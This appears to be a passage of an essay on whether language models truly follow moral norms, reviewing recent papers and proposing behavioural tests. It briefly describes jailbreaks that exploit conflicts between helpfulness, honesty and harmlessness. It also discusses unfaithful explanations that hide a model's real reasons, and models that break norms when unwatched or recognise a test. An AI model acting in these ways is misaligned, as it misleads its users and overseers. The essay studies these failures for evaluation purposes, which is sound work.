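Arbitrary norms are useful in experiments because they can't have appeared in a model's training data, but a newcomer can follow a café's rule against using the left door without understanding the reason for it. Moral norms usually have reasons, and someone who doesn't understand those reasons will eventually misapply the norm.

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A system performs well if it gives morally appropriate outputs, and it is competent if it gives them because of morally relevant considerations. Suppose two models advise a nurse to tell a patient about a mistake with his medicine, one because the patient needs the information to make decisions about his care, and the other because advice about hospitals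 usually recommends openness. They perform equally well, but only the first is competent. Moral competence is close to tracking a moral norm. Haas and colleagues warn that a model's moral reasoning may merely imitate reasoning in its training data, so they want tests that use unfamiliar cases.

The philosopher Raphaël Millière argued in 2025 that current training produces only shallow alignment. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these norms can conflict, and attackers exploit the conflicts. An attacker might insist that an honest assistant would explain how to make a poison. Millière thinks people resist such tricks better because they can notice the conflict and deliberate about which norm matters more, whereas training gives models dispositions to refuse certain requests but not this ability.

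Successful attacks are good evidence that a model's grasp of a norm is fragile, but they do not show that it has no grasp. Con artists exploit people's honesty and kindness too, and we don't conclude that the victims lack these virtues. Anthropic found that the effects of training on reasons carried over to unfamiliar dilemmas, which suggests that how shallow a model's grasp is may depend on how developers train it.

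Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* that adhering to a norm requires a commitment to it. Conforming to the norm is neither sufficient nor necessary for commitment, because people break norms they are committed to. He follows the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, who held that a committed person must be prepared to criticise herself or accept criticism when she falls short, and to try to do better. Commitment in this sense is close to being governed by a norm.

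Because he doubts that anyone will soon be able to read beliefs and desires from inside a network, Fleig-Goldstein proposes a behavioural test. A system is committed to a goal if it keeps doing as well as it can by that goal when its circumstances and abilities change. He calls this a meta-reflective capacity, although it concerns changes of strategy and need not involve conscious reflection. If B(S) is the set of constraints under which system S stops doing as well as it could, then S is more strongly committed than T when

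B(S) ⊂ B(T)

so that everything that defeats S also defeats T, and something else defeats T as well. A vegan who eats meat only when starving is more committed than one who also eats it to avoid offending a host. But we cannot rank her against someone who eats it only to avoid offending a host.

Testers could apply this test to the email assistants by disabling the software that one of them uses to detect secrets. An assistant committed to protecting secrets would look for another way to do so. But the test does not show whether a system can question its goal. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a system could be committed to winning at chess, and by the same test a system that kept finding new ways to flatter people would be committed to flattery.

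Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, set a still higher standard. Aristotle held that full virtue requires practical wisdom, the ability to see what to do in a particular situation, including when to break a rule. Groff and Symons grant for the sake of argument that machine learning could produce the good habits of a "nice teenager", but deny that it could produce wisdom, because no rule or generalisation from examples covers every situation. But wise adults also learned from a limited number of situations, and a network does not need a rule that anyone could state. Groff and Symons also hold that practical wisdom is a power that does not reduce to regular sequences of cause and effect. If they are right about this, no amount of wise behaviour would prove that a machine or a person had it.

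### Tests that could tell them apart

Tests can rule out the patterns that a system is most likely to have learned in place of a norm, although no finite set of tests can rule out every function like quus. Four kinds of test would be especially useful.

| Test | What a pass would show | What a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Train on one kind of norm and test on an unlike kind | The system has learned something general about finding and keeping norms | Its learning may be limited to one kind of norm |
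| Add habits that nobody enforces | It distinguishes what is required from what is common | It copies what is common, or cannot yet tell the difference |
| Change the reasons it gives for a choice | Its stated reasons affect the choice | Its explanation is unreliable |
| Have the teacher make mistakes | It can use a standard to correct its feedback | It misses the mistakes or defers to the teacher |

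Li and colleagues tested transfer only within families. A more demanding experiment would train a model on rules about doors and test it on queues, or move it from the café to a debate. If the model passed, a sceptic could say that every norm in the café came with the same red X, so the model might have learned only to avoid whatever usually precedes that mark. Testers could check this by changing the form of disapproval, for instance from a mark to silence. If the model failed, a defender could point out that someone with excellent manners at home may offend guests at a foreign wedding while still following the manners they know. Failure to transfer would therefore count against a general ability to learn norms, but not against the model's grasp of the norms it had learned.

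The test with irrelevant habits is fairest if the newcomer has seen someone omit the habit without punishment, and if copying it puts the newcomer at a disadvantage. Otherwise a defender can say that copying was a reasonable precaution. A sceptic could say that a system that passes has learned what the community punishes, and might still break a norm when the gain outweighs the punishment. Testers would also need to see what the system does when it believes nobody will enforce the norm, and the results would be uncertain if the system could recognise the test.

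Testers can check whether a model's stated reason affected its decision by changing the details of the case. Suppose a model refuses to tell a manager about an employee's illness and explains that she has not agreed to the disclosure. Testers can repeat the case but add that she has agreed, or change only something irrelevant, such as the manager's name. If only the first change alters the decision, her consent probably mattered to the choice. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues found that explanations can fail such tests. When they showed models example questions whose correct answer was always option A, the models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations did not mention the pattern. Those models are now old, but the method still works.

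If the model passes, a sceptic could reply that it has only learned from text that consent and disclosure go together. This reply is weaker if the model also responds correctly when consent comes from a child or from someone under threat, because a model relying on a simple association would treat all consent alike. A failure would not prove that the model had ignored the norm, either. In an experiment from the 1970s, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose between identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured the pair on the far right but explained their choice by its quality. People can misreport their reasons and still choose well, and a model might do the same.

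The hardest test is whether a system can correct its teacher for good reasons. Suppose a teacher makes 100 rulings and gets 20 wrong. A model that objects to everything will catch all 20 mistakes but also make 80 unjustified objections, so testers have to count both the mistakes it catches and the unjustified objections. They should also reward agreement with the teacher, so that the model gains nothing by objecting, and check whether it withdraws an objection when someone shows the objection was mistaken. Doing well on all these measures would be the best behavioural evidence that a model follows a norm.

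Even then, a sceptic could say that the model had learned a pattern of principled dissent from books or earlier training. A defender could answer that people also learn to dissent from examples, and that a pattern that reliably picks out the justified objections is hard to distinguish from understanding. Both sides would still need to agree on which objections were justified, which is easy in arithmetic but often disputed in ethics. A failure to object would also be ambiguous, because a model might recognise a mistake and keep quiet, as a junior doctor might with a senior one. Developers have some reason to train models to defer, since a system that overrides its teachers is dangerous whenever it is wrong. The test should therefore count sound objections that the system states openly, without requiring it to resist correction.
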